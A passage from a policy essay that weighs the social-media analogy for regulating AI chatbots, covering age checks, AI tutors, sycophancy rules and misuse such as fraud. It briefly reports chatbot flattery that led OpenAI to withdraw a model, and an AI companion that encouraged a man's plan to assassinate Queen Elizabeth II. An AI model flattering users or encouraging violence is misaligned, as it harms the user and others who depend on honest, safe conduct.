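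The evidence from social media mostly supports ITIF's position on warning labels and simple time limits. It shows less about age limits than ITIF suggests, because Australia's platforms had not asked many children to confirm their age. Chatbot companies may find it easier to check ages, since users can give strong hints in conversation, such as mentioning a Year 9 teacher. But keeping children off chatbots could still be harder than keeping them off social media, because they can turn to small foreign apps or to models that run on a home computer.

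ITIF's argument about what children could lose is stronger. Given the gains in Sierra Leone's classrooms, a law that deterred companies from offering AI tutors would do real harm. But the trial in Turkish schools shows that a tool's effects depend heavily on its design. This is a reason to regulate how chatbots treat children while preserving children's access to them.

ITIF also tells lawmakers not to "scapegoat sycophancy", but that advice is hard to accept. Flattery makes people more willing to return to a chatbot, OpenAI withdrew a model because of it, and children can learn algebra without it. But it is difficult to write a rule that separates flattery from encouragement, and New York has left that to its attorney general and the courts.

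### Harms that the comparison leaves out

The remedies borrowed from social media are all meant for products that harm users by keeping them engaged. Many of the dangers of AI are different. A fraudster may need only ten minutes with an assistant to get 50 convincing fake letters from a bank. He is an adult, he isn't lonely, and he gets exactly what he wanted, but the letters harm strangers. Neither an age check nor a reminder to take a break would stop him.

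Mill's principle doesn't protect him, because he is harming other people. Restricting him is therefore easier to justify than restricting the widower, but it requires different tools. The developer can train the model to refuse, look for accounts that send suspicious requests, and close them. These measures also reduce privacy and lead the model to refuse some honest users, and the research on screen time doesn't show how to weigh those drawbacks.

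Some cases fall in between. Voinea and colleagues mention a man whose AI companion encouraged his plan to assassinate Queen Elizabeth II. Rules against flattery and emotional appeals might have made that companion less dangerous, but he was 19, so rules for minors would not have covered him. The ethicists' account of responsibility covers more here than the social media model does, because responsibility depends on what the company could foresee and prevent, whether the victim is the user or someone else.

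The comparison with social media addiction also doesn't help with a chatbot's single wrong answer about a drug dose, a biased program that sorts job applications, or an illustrator's loss of work to an image generator. The first can harm someone who rarely uses a chatbot, and the other two can harm people who never use one. For deliberate misuse, banks are a closer precedent than Instagram. They must identify their customers and report suspicious payments, regardless of how much time customers spend with them.
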